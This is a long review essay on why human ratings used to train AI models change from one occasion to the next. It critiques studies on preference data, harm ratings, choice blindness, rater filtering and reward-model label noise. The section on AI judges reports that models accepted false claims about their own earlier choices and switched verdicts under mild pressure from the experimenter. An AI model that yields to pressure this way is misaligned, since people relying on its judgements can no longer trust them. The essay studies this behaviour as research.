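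The researchers selected these cases for having changed, so, as they acknowledge, the 57% is not an estimate of how much feedback is empty. The 25 non-attitudes make up less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs, and even that figure wouldn't apply to other ratings. People rarely send a chatbot the same message twice or get the same reply twice unless the exchange is formulaic, such as a greeting or a thank-you, so accidental repeats contain an unusual amount of material that nobody has reason to care about.

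### How content shaped the categories

In all 44 cases, the score changed but the item did not, so by the researchers' own decision procedure they should all have been non-attitudes. Instead, the researchers sorted the cases by judging what kind of content each involved, how good the reply was, how the scores differed, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

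| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Artifact | Uncrystallized preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work, such as a story | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The coding rules used by Ghafouri and colleagues would have produced much of the strong link they found between content and category, whatever the raters were thinking. Their profile of a typical non-attitude specifies generic or factual content, and their profile of a constructed preference specifies opinion, values or a piece of work. They say that content informed each decision without dictating it, and they take the link as a sign that their categories are meaningful.

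Even the differing ratings of the greeting have other possible explanations. The text is perfect as a greeting but unremarkable as a piece of writing, and a rater might reasonably wonder which to judge on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The rater may have judged one on one occasion and the other on the next, which would be a problem with the scale.

The evidence on contested-value content is limited to the four value-laden cases. The researchers called one of these uncrystallized. In it, an AI model agreed with a user that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the rater scored the reply 63 and 85. The researchers saw ambivalence because the subject was value-laden and the scores were moderate and fairly close. They put the role-model reply, whose scores were 33 points apart rather than 22, in a different category. Yet a person who values both neutrality and plain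 speaking could easily have produced either pair of scores, so some of the 14 constructed preferences may well have come from people who were ambivalent.

### Two occasions or one?

PRISM's design casts doubt on the researchers' description of the 44 cases as ratings from different occasions. After the opening message, participants saw two replies from the same model side by side. Short replies would sometimes have been identical, and the participant would then have rated both copies at the same time.

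The wording of the messages suggests this. One was "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", and the one about insurrection began "I disagree." Few people would probably type either message twice, word for word, in separate conversations. The greeting, however, probably did recur, since three scores for one model's reply would need at least two turns.

Someone rating two identical replies might move one slider and barely touch the other, or score them differently because the task seems to call for a winner. Four of the nine PRISM examples printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, about the middle of the slider. Ratings like these would still be poor training data, but they couldn't show whether an opinion lasts from one day to the next.

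Ratings given on separate occasions are also hard to compare because a reply to an opening message appeared alongside up to three others. A greeting may look better next to a rambling reply than next to a more charming one.

### Seven pairs of prompts

The second dataset has the opposite problem, because nobody rated the same item twice. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 (such as asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (such as asking how to traffic children).

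Li and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as a sign of differing values. Their data offer some support for this, since safety models predicted a rater's judgements better after the researchers adapted them to that rater. However, raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Because no one rated the same prompt twice, the rest could be lasting personal views or momentary fluctuation.

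Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged the prompts in three of those pairs to be equivalent in meaning. Across those three pairs, raters' scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first prompt | Average harm, second prompt | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% of 100 raters |
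| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% of 90 raters |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% of 91 raters |

The two prompts in the first pair are equally harmless, but they are different questions, so the pair doesn't test wording. One is about which degrees are most common among the bank's senior executives, and the other is about where its chief executive went to college.

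The prompts about the app aren't clearly equivalent either. One asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". Under the researchers' own criteria, a prompt that states a protective purpose should count as less harmful, but they apply this rule to a pair about self-injury and not to this one.

One reactor prompt is about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would probably find both worrying, but a layperson might see sabotage in the first and reckless production targets in the second. One rater scored them 100 and 0, which is hard to justify under any interpretation, but the average gap of 15 points may reflect a real difference in what the prompts suggest.

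The way the prompts were written makes this more likely. Li and colleagues told an AI model to write 11 versions of each of 5,692 original prompts, ranging from completely benign to unmistakably harmful, and then selected at most two versions of any original. If the similar pairs are two versions of the same original, as seems likely, the model wrote them to differ in harmfulness.

The averages also suggest different kinds of instability. On the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. That looks more like general unsteadiness than a response to particular words. The average shifted noticeably only for the reactor prompts. No group rated identical prompts twice, so it is unclear how much of either change the wording caused.

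The other four pairs differed in meaning, and the researchers decided before their analysis which prompt in each was worse. In 7.9% of cases, raters scored the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. The researchers interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, though they accept that unusual values or confusion about the scale could also produce them.

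A follow-up survey gave 15 people two pairs of reworded PluriHarms prompts. Two participants (about 13%) changed their rating by 15 points or more on at least one pair. The paper also reports an average shift of 17.7 points between the two versions, which seems odd given that so few people moved that far.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that unstable ratings distort the verdict of a whole group. They gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as child harm or privacy:

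inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that less consistent raters tend to be more lenient, so averaging the ratings won't simply cancel out the inconsistency.

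But the ratio measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts, and Li and colleagues deliberately varied the prompts' harmfulness. A rater who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's will have a higher ratio than one who gives 90 to everything involving children, although she may give exactly the same scores next month. In the researchers' statistical model, the ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters, as one would expect if it depended heavily on how mixed each theme's prompts were.

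The scale's upper limit may also explain some of the correlation. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts about weapons 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A stricter rater draws the same distinctions but would score each prompt 30 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, she has to give 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. Her scores have a variance of 16, compared with 200 for the lenient rater's.

Dividing by each person's own general variability only partly corrects for this. Suppose both also rate five milder prompts on another theme. His scores are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each of hers is 30 points higher. Random sets of five from each person's ten scores would have an average variance of about 978 for him and 608 for her. On the weapons theme, his inconsistency ratio is therefore about 0.20 and hers about 0.03, even though they differ only in strictness.

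Lenient raters' scores can bunch at 0 in the same way, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. The appendices describe the correction for each rater's general variability but no check for bunching near 100. A simple check would be to recalculate the correlation using only themes whose scores stay well away from both 0 and 100.

The paper's appendix shows that excluding the less consistent half of raters reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. The paper reports this figure as 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five raters from each half and compared their majority verdicts with those of groups drawn from all raters. Using only the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts, or 7.3%, and the published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two percentages.

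Even the 11.3% figure is hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to fall near the middle of the harm range, where a few votes can change the result, and because a panel of stricter people will call more prompts harmful. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many verdicts change by chance.

### Could it all be carelessness?

The most important of the objections the authors discuss is that raters may have been inattentive. They reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters handled clear-cut prompts sensibly but still gave very different scores to supposedly equivalent ones. This is a fair point, because occasional random clicking should have produced about as many large differences on the harmless Goldman Sachs prompts as on the others, and those prompts produced far fewer. Still, an attention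 check can't rule out a lapse on one difficult prompt, and technical wording about reactors is easier to misread. The authors also argue that different kinds of PRISM content produced different kinds of inconsistency, but this is weak evidence because content helped to determine the categories.

Another objection is that statisticians could extend existing models of random error to cover unstable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic but say that these models would also have to represent systematic influences, such as wording. By their own figures, the reactor prompts might need such a model, while the changes in ratings on the app prompts mostly cancelled out.

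Critics might also say that human feedback must be good enough because models trained on it work well. The researchers offer possible explanations: the faults may not matter in ordinary use, models may learn the reliable patterns despite them, or the human ratings used to test models may share the same faults. They don't claim to know which is right. Another objection is that developers now rely more on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers reply that contested judgements can't be checked this way and still depend on people.

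They defend their assumptions as modest because they need to show only that *some* ratings don't express a preference. The examples of the greeting and the tormented cat make that easy to believe. But, as they acknowledge, this doesn't establish what share of ratings reflects a stable preference. Asking people to make the same choice again is more informative. Ten people who chose between AI replies made the same choice 68% of the time after three days, but that figure doesn't separate missing preferences from close calls.

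### Defending a choice they didn't make

We might expect people with real preferences to notice when someone attributes the wrong one to them. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in 50 people recruited online, who each chose the better of two AI replies 20 times. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences.

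On half of the trials, participants saw only their chosen reply on a new page, where they were asked to explain the choice. Four times per participant, the page secretly showed the rejected reply instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

In 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), the person's explanation didn't mention that anything was wrong, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected reply instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

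In many cases, these people's written explanations suggest that they did have a preference. Wu had AI models classify the explanations, then checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation contained | Trials |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen reply | 18 (9.0%) |
| Details from the reply the person had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Details from the swapped reply | 42 (21.0%) |
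| General praise that could fit either | 71 (35.5%) |

When people didn't object but gave specific reasons, 62% of their explanations matched the original choice. Those people seem to have remembered why they chose a reply but not noticed that a different one was on the screen, perhaps because they hardly looked at it. Nine people who never objected during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed late, or kept quiet because they assumed it was a technical fault. Wu cites measurements of pupil size suggesting that people sometimes register a swap without reporting it.

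The 42 explanations based on the swapped reply are better evidence that people can invent reasons, but they don't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. A person may sincerely prefer the clearer of two short texts about Lucifer, forget the wording within seconds, and assume the page recorded her answer correctly. Participants also agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so many of the choices were probably close.

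Researchers could test directly whether a preference is stable by showing people both replies again, in a new order, and asking them to choose. Someone with a real preference should tend to pick the same reply even with a poor memory, while someone with no preference should do so only about half the time. Wu suggests studying the stability of repeated choices in future work.

Earlier research suggests that the result depends on what people are judging. When Petter Johansson and colleagues swapped photographs of faces in 2005, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. In a 2012 study, Lars Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed people's answers about moral issues. According to Wu, people noticed between 33% and 50% of those changes, although some defended the opposite of what they had said.

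People therefore seem more likely to recognise their own moral positions than to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they picked. Contested-value content involves both. A rater who thinks it is always wrong to help someone die would probably object if told she had preferred a reply endorsing it, but she might well miss a swap between two neutral replies that differ in how much they cover palliative care. Wu didn't select pairs for moral or political content, so the 91% figure shouldn't be applied to either case.

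The 91% finding matters more for explanations, which a developer might ask raters to give as a safeguard, than for the accuracy of the labels. A fluent explanation can't confirm that the recorded label is the one the rater meant to give. But the finding doesn't mean that most labels are wrong, because the participant's original choice was recorded before the swap, and ordinary rating websites don't switch people's answers.

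Swaps can also change what people think. Wu describes experiments in which false feedback about which face someone had chosen influenced their later choices, and in which reversed political answers shifted how people intended to vote. Reminding raters of their earlier scores before a second rating may therefore create some of the consistency that researchers are trying to measure.

### AI models as judges

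Developers could have AI models compare the replies instead of people, who may forget which one they chose. Wu tested 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, on 200 pairs. After each choice, the experimenter told the model it had chosen the other reply and asked it to explain why.

Nine of the 15 models accepted the false choice in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. But the models could still read their earlier answers, so they only had to check the text. When the first answer contained only a letter, with no reasoning, four models accepted the false choice significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the experimenter almost every time.

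Mild pressure changed the models' choices much more often than deception did. In another condition, the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model switched in 91% of trials. Several of these models were small or already dated, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. A developer can avoid this problem by not challenging the judge model's choices. But when a model repeats a verdict because it can read its previous answer, the repetition doesn't show that it would reach the same verdict independently.

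### Which unstable labels do the most damage?

Wu also deliberately reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the altered data. Randomly reversing about 16% of labels halved a small model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model put in the right order, changed little at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

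The usual formula for reward models explains how the gap can shrink so much while accuracy holds up. If raters prefer reply A with probability p and a fraction s of the labels are then reversed, the share of labels favouring A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Suppose 90% of raters prefer A, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. With 20% of labels reversed, 74% still favour A, and the gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The model then predicts a weaker preference but ranks the replies in the same order. With half of the labels reversed, they carry no information, and Wu found that a model trained on them did no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 replies. The model's own scores for the chosen replies kept rising as the number of replies grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the model was working.

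Raters probably waver most over close calls, so random errors are not the most worrying kind. Wu therefore also reversed 30% of the labels by choosing either the clearest or the closest pairs. Reversing the clearest pairs left the score gap largely intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly eliminated it. In the smaller model, reversing the closest pairs changed which reply scored higher on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs and 20% for random ones.

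The result is surprising, since a label that contradicts an obvious difference ought to mislead a model more than one that reverses a near tie. Wu says that close pairs drive much of what a reward model learns. In this training, a label changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gives to the opposite ranking. That probability is about 0.5 for a close pair and 0.1 for a clear pair the model ranks correctly with 90% confidence. But reversing the label on the clear pair raises that probability to 0.9, so this explanation is incomplete. The finding needs testing on other data before anyone bases a policy on it.

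The experiment also reversed *every* label on the closest pairs, which goes further than real raters would. People who are evenly torn between two replies would choose each about half the time, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn to give the replies roughly equal scores. For two replies about assisted dying, equal scores would fairly summarize the views of raters who see strong reasons on both sides, but raters who didn't care would produce the same scores.

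## How should unstable ratings be diagnosed and used?

Repeating, rewording and reordering questions each rule out some explanations for a changed rating, and a developer learns most by doing all three with the same people.

### One study that combines the tests

Suppose 200 raters each judge 60 items. Each item is a pair of AI replies to the same message, and the rater picks the better one. Forty items are contested. In one of them, both replies are sympathetic to a woman whose father has motor neurone disease, but reply A outlines the law on assisted dying, while reply B leaves it out and concentrates on palliative care. Ten are clear-cut because one reply is about the wrong subject. In the last ten, the replies don't differ in any meaningful way, such as two greetings that differ by one word.

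Each rater sees six of the 60 items (10%) in all four sessions, which are two weeks apart, and the other 54 only once. Of the six repeated items, four are contested, one is clear-cut and one has nothing to judge. Each repeated item looks the same in two of the sessions. Of the remaining two, it has a reworded question in one and the replies swap sides in the other. A computer randomizes the order of these versions and assigns the repeats so that 20 raters repeat each item.

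The reworded question for a contested item takes one of three forms, again chosen at random. The first stresses a reason to prefer reply A ("bearing in mind that a dying man is entitled to know his options"), and the second stresses a reason to prefer reply B. The third is neutral but defines "better", for instance as how well the reply handles the moral question rather than how well it reads.

In a separate short session, raters rate the strength of the reasons for preferring reply A from 0 to 10, ignoring any reasons for B, and then do the reverse. An ambivalence index combines these two ratings. Raters also say how certain they are. Half of them do this short session before all the others and half do it after, because thinking about reasons can change people's choices, and choosing can change the reasons they report.

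The table shows the results expected from each cause acting alone. Where two cells in a row have the same letter, that test can't distinguish between those causes.

| Test | Ambivalence | Non-attitude | Carelessness | Unclear question | Real change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, unchanged | Switches back and forth (a) | Switches back and forth (a) | Switches back and forth (a) | Switches back and forth (a) | Switches once, then stays |
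| Contested, one side stressed | Moves towards that side (a) | May take the hint (a) | No clear direction (b) | No clear direction (b) | No clear direction (b) |
| Contested, meaning spelled out | Still switches (a) | Still switches (a) | Still switches (a) | Settles | Switches once, then stays |
| Contested, replies swapped | May favour left or right (a) | May favour left or right (a) | May favour left or right (a) | Side makes no difference (b) | Side makes no difference (b) |
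| Clear-cut, all versions | Steady (a) | Steady (a) | Some wrong choices | Steady (a) | Steady (a) |
| Nothing to judge, all versions | Near chance, or always one side (a) | Near chance, or always one side (a) | Near chance, or always one side (a) | Near chance, or always one side (a) | Near chance, or always one side (a) |
| Strength of reasons | Strong for both replies | Weak for both replies | No regular pattern | Stronger for one reply (a) | Stronger for one reply (a) |
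| Certainty | Low or high (a) | Usually low | Low or high (a) | Low or high (a) | Usually high |

Most of the tests don't separate ambivalence from having no opinion. The clearest difference is in how strong people's reasons are on each side, but measuring it depends on honest answers. Someone who has never thought about assisted dying might enter 5 for both sides because it looks reasonable.

The items with nothing to judge help check this, although all five causes predict the same choices on them. They show how raters behave when they have no preference, including how often they pick the reply on the left and how strong they say their reasons are. If many raters report strong reasons for both replies in a pair of greetings, then 5s for both replies about assisted dying mean very little.

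Comparing changes across items and raters can also help identify their cause. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary raters who label remarks as offensive or not. Both change their label for "Oh, that's just perfect", which could be sincere or sarcastic, but only one also changes their label for "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard". Changes by many people on one item suggest a problem with the item, and changes by one person on many items suggest a problem with the rater. But a subject that leaves many people torn will also produce many changes on one item, so the developer still needs to know the raters' reasons.

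### What the budget buys

Each rater gives 78 ratings instead of 60, so the repeats add about 30% to the study's cost. The study also takes six weeks, and some raters will drop out. Fewer than a third of the people whom Keswani and colleagues recruited for their kidney study gave valid answers in at least three sessions. At that rate, a developer would have to recruit about 700 people to finish with 200.

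The study gives a good estimate of how consistent the group is as a whole. It yields 800 exact repeats of contested items. If raters make the same choice in 80% of them, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way when all raters are equally consistent. The margin is about 4 points if 40% of the raters toss a coin on every contested item and the others always repeat their choice, because four answers from one rater then provide less information about the group than one answer from each of four raters.

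A developer can learn almost nothing about any one rater from four exact repeats on contested items. For a rater who repeats 80% of her choices, the margin of error is roughly 40 percentage points, and she would have to repeat all 60 items to bring it down to 10. The developer can't diagnose her from the pattern of her answers either, because a rater who answers by coin toss and sees an item four times has a 6 in 16 chance of switching exactly once, which looks the same as a lasting change of mind.

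The most interesting comparison, whether raters with strong reasons on both sides follow the reason that is stressed, is also one of the least precise. Across all raters, the study can estimate the gap between stressing A's side and stressing B's side to within about 9 points. But if only a quarter of these ratings come from torn raters, the margin for that group is about 17 points. A developer who mainly wants this comparison would do better to drop the other rewording and recruit more people.

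Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated items is worth having, but leave open how little a developer could spend and still improve the data.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

The same researchers recommend excluding or down-weighting answers from people who have no preference, and improving the question when people construct a preference on the spot. Answers given without a preference are effectively random, so they contain no information about values and shrink the differences that a reward model learns.

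Raters who choose at random are hard to identify. If the developer in the example drops everyone who changes two or more of the four contested choices, she will lose 18% of the raters who normally repeat 80% of their choices and keep 31% of those who choose at random.

Removing torn raters may also change the result. Imagine that 50 of 100 raters always prefer reply A, 20 always prefer reply B, and 30 are torn and pick A 40% of the time. Reply A then wins 62% of comparisons. If the developer removes the torn raters, A wins 71%, and the gap between the two replies' scores in a reward model almost doubles, from 0.49 to 0.92, so the model becomes more confident that A is better. A similar effect could explain the flipped majority verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues reported when they filtered harm ratings, though differences in strictness could also explain them.

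In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filters on two datasets that still contained known bad raters, whom the original researchers had identified partly through attention checks. In one dataset, 123 people rated potentially harmful language, and in the other, 207 online workers gave opinions about their work. The filters scored raters by how well their labels fitted with everyone else's, so they measured agreement with others rather than self-consistency.

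Removing the worst-scoring 2–4% of raters worked best, but on the survey of workers, no filter identified bad raters more accurately than keeping everyone. When the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters. Many of the people removed were genuine raters with minority views.

The study also found that most bad raters gave answers much like anyone else's, and that the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. A filter based on self-consistency would fail to remove these repetitive raters.

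Some developers filter out far more than 5%. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) reports that its filters removed 62% of about 1.15 million ratings of AI-generated images of people wearing clothes. One filter excluded people who disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases. Another discarded whole questionnaires with low agreement. Average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550, but filtering out disagreement was bound to raise it, so the increase is weak evidence that the remaining ratings are better.

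A milder approach targets only extreme inconsistency. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of personal taste in images and video, flagged anyone whose repeated ratings differed by an amount more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Together with other checks, including one for answering too fast, this removed 16 of 145 people. Few ordinary raters would fail such a test, but on contested-value content it could flag someone who swings from one end of the scale to the other because of two strong convictions.

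Very high consistency can also be a warning sign. Shvets suggests that labels that stay unusually stable over months may come from an AI model, and cites an estimate that 33–46% of online workers in one study had used AI for writing tasks. Her own evidence comes from a single human expert, which is too little to set a threshold. But a developer who keeps only the most consistent raters may be selecting people who use a chatbot to answer.

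### Giving some raters less weight

Down-weighting unreliable raters avoids a sharp cut-off. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability and infers a separate label for each group of raters, such as men and women. A rater who disagrees with the majority but agrees with her own group keeps her weight.

In simulated data where 20% of raters belonged to a minority group, the model recovered most of that group's labels, while older methods increasingly failed to. Its estimates of individual reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that assumes each item has one right answer. The model requires a lot of data for small groups, though. Five ratings per item were enough to reach 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were not enough when it made up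 10%.

The researchers then trained language models on real labels. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's label distribution better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or every rater's raw labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to contested-value content, NUTMEG made no significant difference.

NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group gives the same label when they make an effort, and it treats any other label as noise. If a woman were torn over assisted dying, her ratings would count for less whenever she departed from the label NUTMEG inferred for other women. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because their artificial raters followed the same assumption.

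*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assesses raters with a simpler model, in which a rater either judges a comparison carefully or picks at random. Under this model, a rater who is evenly torn on an item would look careless on that item. A company that tied pay to these estimates of carefulness would reward raters for having simple views or pretending to have them.

### Averaging, or predicting a spread

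A developer can average repeated ratings instead of removing unstable ones. This works well for slips. A rater who gives her usual answer 88.7% of the time will give it in at least two of three showings about 96% of the time. But if a rater is equally likely to give either of two answers, the majority of three ratings is also equally likely to be either, even though it looks more trustworthy than a single rating.

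Averages can also hide a change of view. If a rater scores a reply 5 in March and 1 in April because her own father has fallen ill, the average of 3 describes an opinion she may never have held. The second rating can be the better one, as it seems to have been when two raters rescored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. Averaging would have mixed their confused early scores with the later ones. Scores changed most for the texts on which the raters had disagreed most, although extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when texts are rated again. Keeping the separate scores, with their dates, takes almost no extra work and preserves more information than an average.

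Another option is to train a model to predict the spread of ratings. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes reward models that predict a reply's average score and the uncertainty around it. They learn from the share of raters who chose each reply, so a 62–38 split counts differently from a 95–5 split, whereas majority votes would count both as a win for the same reply. Xu and colleagues argue that companies should publish each rater's labels so that others can build such models. They warn that training on combined labels rewards a model for being equally decisive whether or not people agree.

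Raw labels are not always the best training data, however. In the politeness experiment with NUTMEG, even a model trained on majority votes predicted each group's spread of labels better than one trained on every rater separately, because the raw labels contained more noise. A model also cannot learn whether a 62–38 split comes from firm but opposite views or from wavering unless some raters have answered the same question twice. With those repeat answers, a developer could train it to predict separately how much people differ from each other and how much each person varies.

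AI can also help decide which items to repeat. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, trained models to predict which arguments on controversial topics raters would link to different values, such as personal security or concern for others. One approach predicted each of four raters' labels and checked whether they differed. Another predicted disagreement directly. With the same language model, the direct approach scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines the share of divisive arguments a model finds with the share of arguments it flags that are in fact divisive. The indirect approach scored 0.30, and random guessing scored 0.51.

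The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers could balance the training data only for the direct approach. The models also predicted disagreement between people, so they may not find the items on which one person wavers. They could still help a developer with a small budget for repeat ratings choose items that are likely to be contested.

### Letting people say they are torn

Most rating tasks force a choice or offer a single way out, but some offer more. In a check of AI answers with known solutions, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had raters choose between reply A, reply B, "Tie", and "Both bad / cannot judge". "Tie" there means that the replies are equally good. A rater who sees strong but different reasons for each reply would have to choose one of the last two options, and neither quite describes her view.

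*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with a task in which raters select every answer they find reasonable. Suppose 100 raters judge a reply, and 40 find only "acceptable" reasonable, 20 find only "unacceptable" reasonable, and 40 find both reasonable. If the raters who find both reasonable have to choose one and split evenly, the totals are 60 for "acceptable" and 40 for "unacceptable". If three-quarters of them choose "unacceptable", perhaps because of the wording, the totals are 50–50. If raters can select both answers, the counts are 40, 20 and 40 in both cases.

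A rater may select both answers without being torn, because they think reasonable people could give either one. A torn rater may believe that exactly one answer is right but not know which. For contested-value content, clearer options would be "I see strong reasons on both sides", "I have no preference", "I don't know enough to judge" and "the question is unclear".

Like a "don't know" option, a "torn" option could attract people who would rather not work out their view. One compromise is to ask raters for a choice and then ask how they arrived at it. The developer still gets a usable label from everyone and can check the explanations against repeated ratings. People who report strong reasons on both sides should change their choices more than people who report a clear preference, and their separate ratings for and against should both be high. If neither is true, the "torn" label isn't measuring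 much. The label isn't reliable for a single rater, since people sometimes don't notice a conflict while answering.

### Giving people time to deliberate

Deliberation might help torn raters reach a view they can stand by, and might help all raters notice mistakes. The closest evidence comes from *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the source of the sentence-pair data that Chew and colleagues later analysed. Its four raters came back to judge their own and each other's explanations.

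The raters failed to endorse 11% of their own earlier explanations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on the original labels was 0.35. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers counted only labels that the rater who assigned them still endorsed, and to 0.69 with only labels that most of the other raters endorsed. Much of the last increase is automatic, because removing labels that other raters reject makes the remaining labels agree. But the raters did catch errors of their own, and many items kept more than one label that the rater who assigned it still endorsed. The raters were judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a good argument can settle more on that question than on assisted dying.

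People may also change their ratings simply because they have seen the expected answer. In *DeliChess* (2026), trainees learning to label conversations about chess matched a reference set of labels 65.4% of the time before seeing it and 92.3% of the time afterward. The paper warns that the second figure measures how well they responded to the reference, not how reliably they would label on their own.

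Groups can also put less obvious pressure on raters. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes raters who discussed whether sentences were prejudiced against disabled people. Their agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate over several rounds, but the labels also changed between rounds, so discussion alone can't explain the increase. The raters said that in a group they felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" and chose "unrelated" instead. On a subject like abortion or assisted dying, the same caution could keep raters from expressing disagreement.

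A developer who tries deliberation should record a private rating before the discussion, another right after it, and a third two weeks later. If people return to their original ratings, the discussion only changed what they were thinking about at the time. Some people may stay torn after hearing every argument, and the developer should record that too.

### How well could a model possibly score?

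Developers often score a model by how frequently it predicts a person's rating correctly. If people sometimes rate the same item differently, no model can be right every time. However, the best possible score can be higher than the rate at which people repeat their own ratings.

Imagine a perfect predictor that knows how likely each rater is to give each answer, and always predicts her more likely one. If she gives that answer with probability p, the predictor is right p of the time. The chance r that she repeats herself is p² + (1 − p)², which means that

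p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

When r is 0.80 for every rater, p is 0.887, so the best possible score is 88.7%. A rater matches her own earlier answer less often than the predictor matches her because either of her two answers may be unusual, while the predictor always gives her usual answer.

In the other population that repeats 80% of its answers, 60% of people have a fixed view and 40% choose either answer with equal probability. The predictor is always right about the first group and right half the time about the second, so its overall accuracy is 80%. These two cases are the extremes, so any other population with an 80% repeat rate has a ceiling on accuracy between 80% and 88.7%, depending on how unevenly the wavering is spread across people.

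| Average repeat rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 74.4% | 74.4% | 84.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

The 74.4% figure is the repeat rate for offensive-language labels in the four-task experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues. A model that predicted 75% of those raters' individual labels could be near the accuracy ceiling or 10 points below it. The 68% figure comes from repeated choices between AI replies in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. It is only a rough guide to the ceiling there because raters could also answer "about the same".

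A model that predicts choices accurately can provide evidence about the raters. If raters repeat 80% of their choices and a model correctly predicts 86% of the same people's new choices on the same kind of items, the population can't consist only of fixed raters and coin-tossers. This inference needs a precise estimate of the repeat rate, which is a reason to measure it across a whole group. Low model accuracy is harder to interpret, because any cause of instability can produce it, as in the kidney study.

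The cause of unstable ratings also determines whether the ceiling on a model's accuracy can rise and whether it should. Careful checking can remove slips, and a clearer question can remove misreadings. When people are truly torn between two replies, the correct prediction is a 50% chance for each, but scoring only right and wrong answers gives a model no credit for it. A fairer test compares the model's predicted probabilities with how often people choose each reply.

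### Do AI raters solve the problem?

AI models can rate an item hundreds of times without fatigue, and they usually repeat their earlier rating much more often than people do. Reiter, Kern and colleagues tested how far this consistency goes in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026). Seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each model labelled the tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model judged the two labels together or separately and in which order, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

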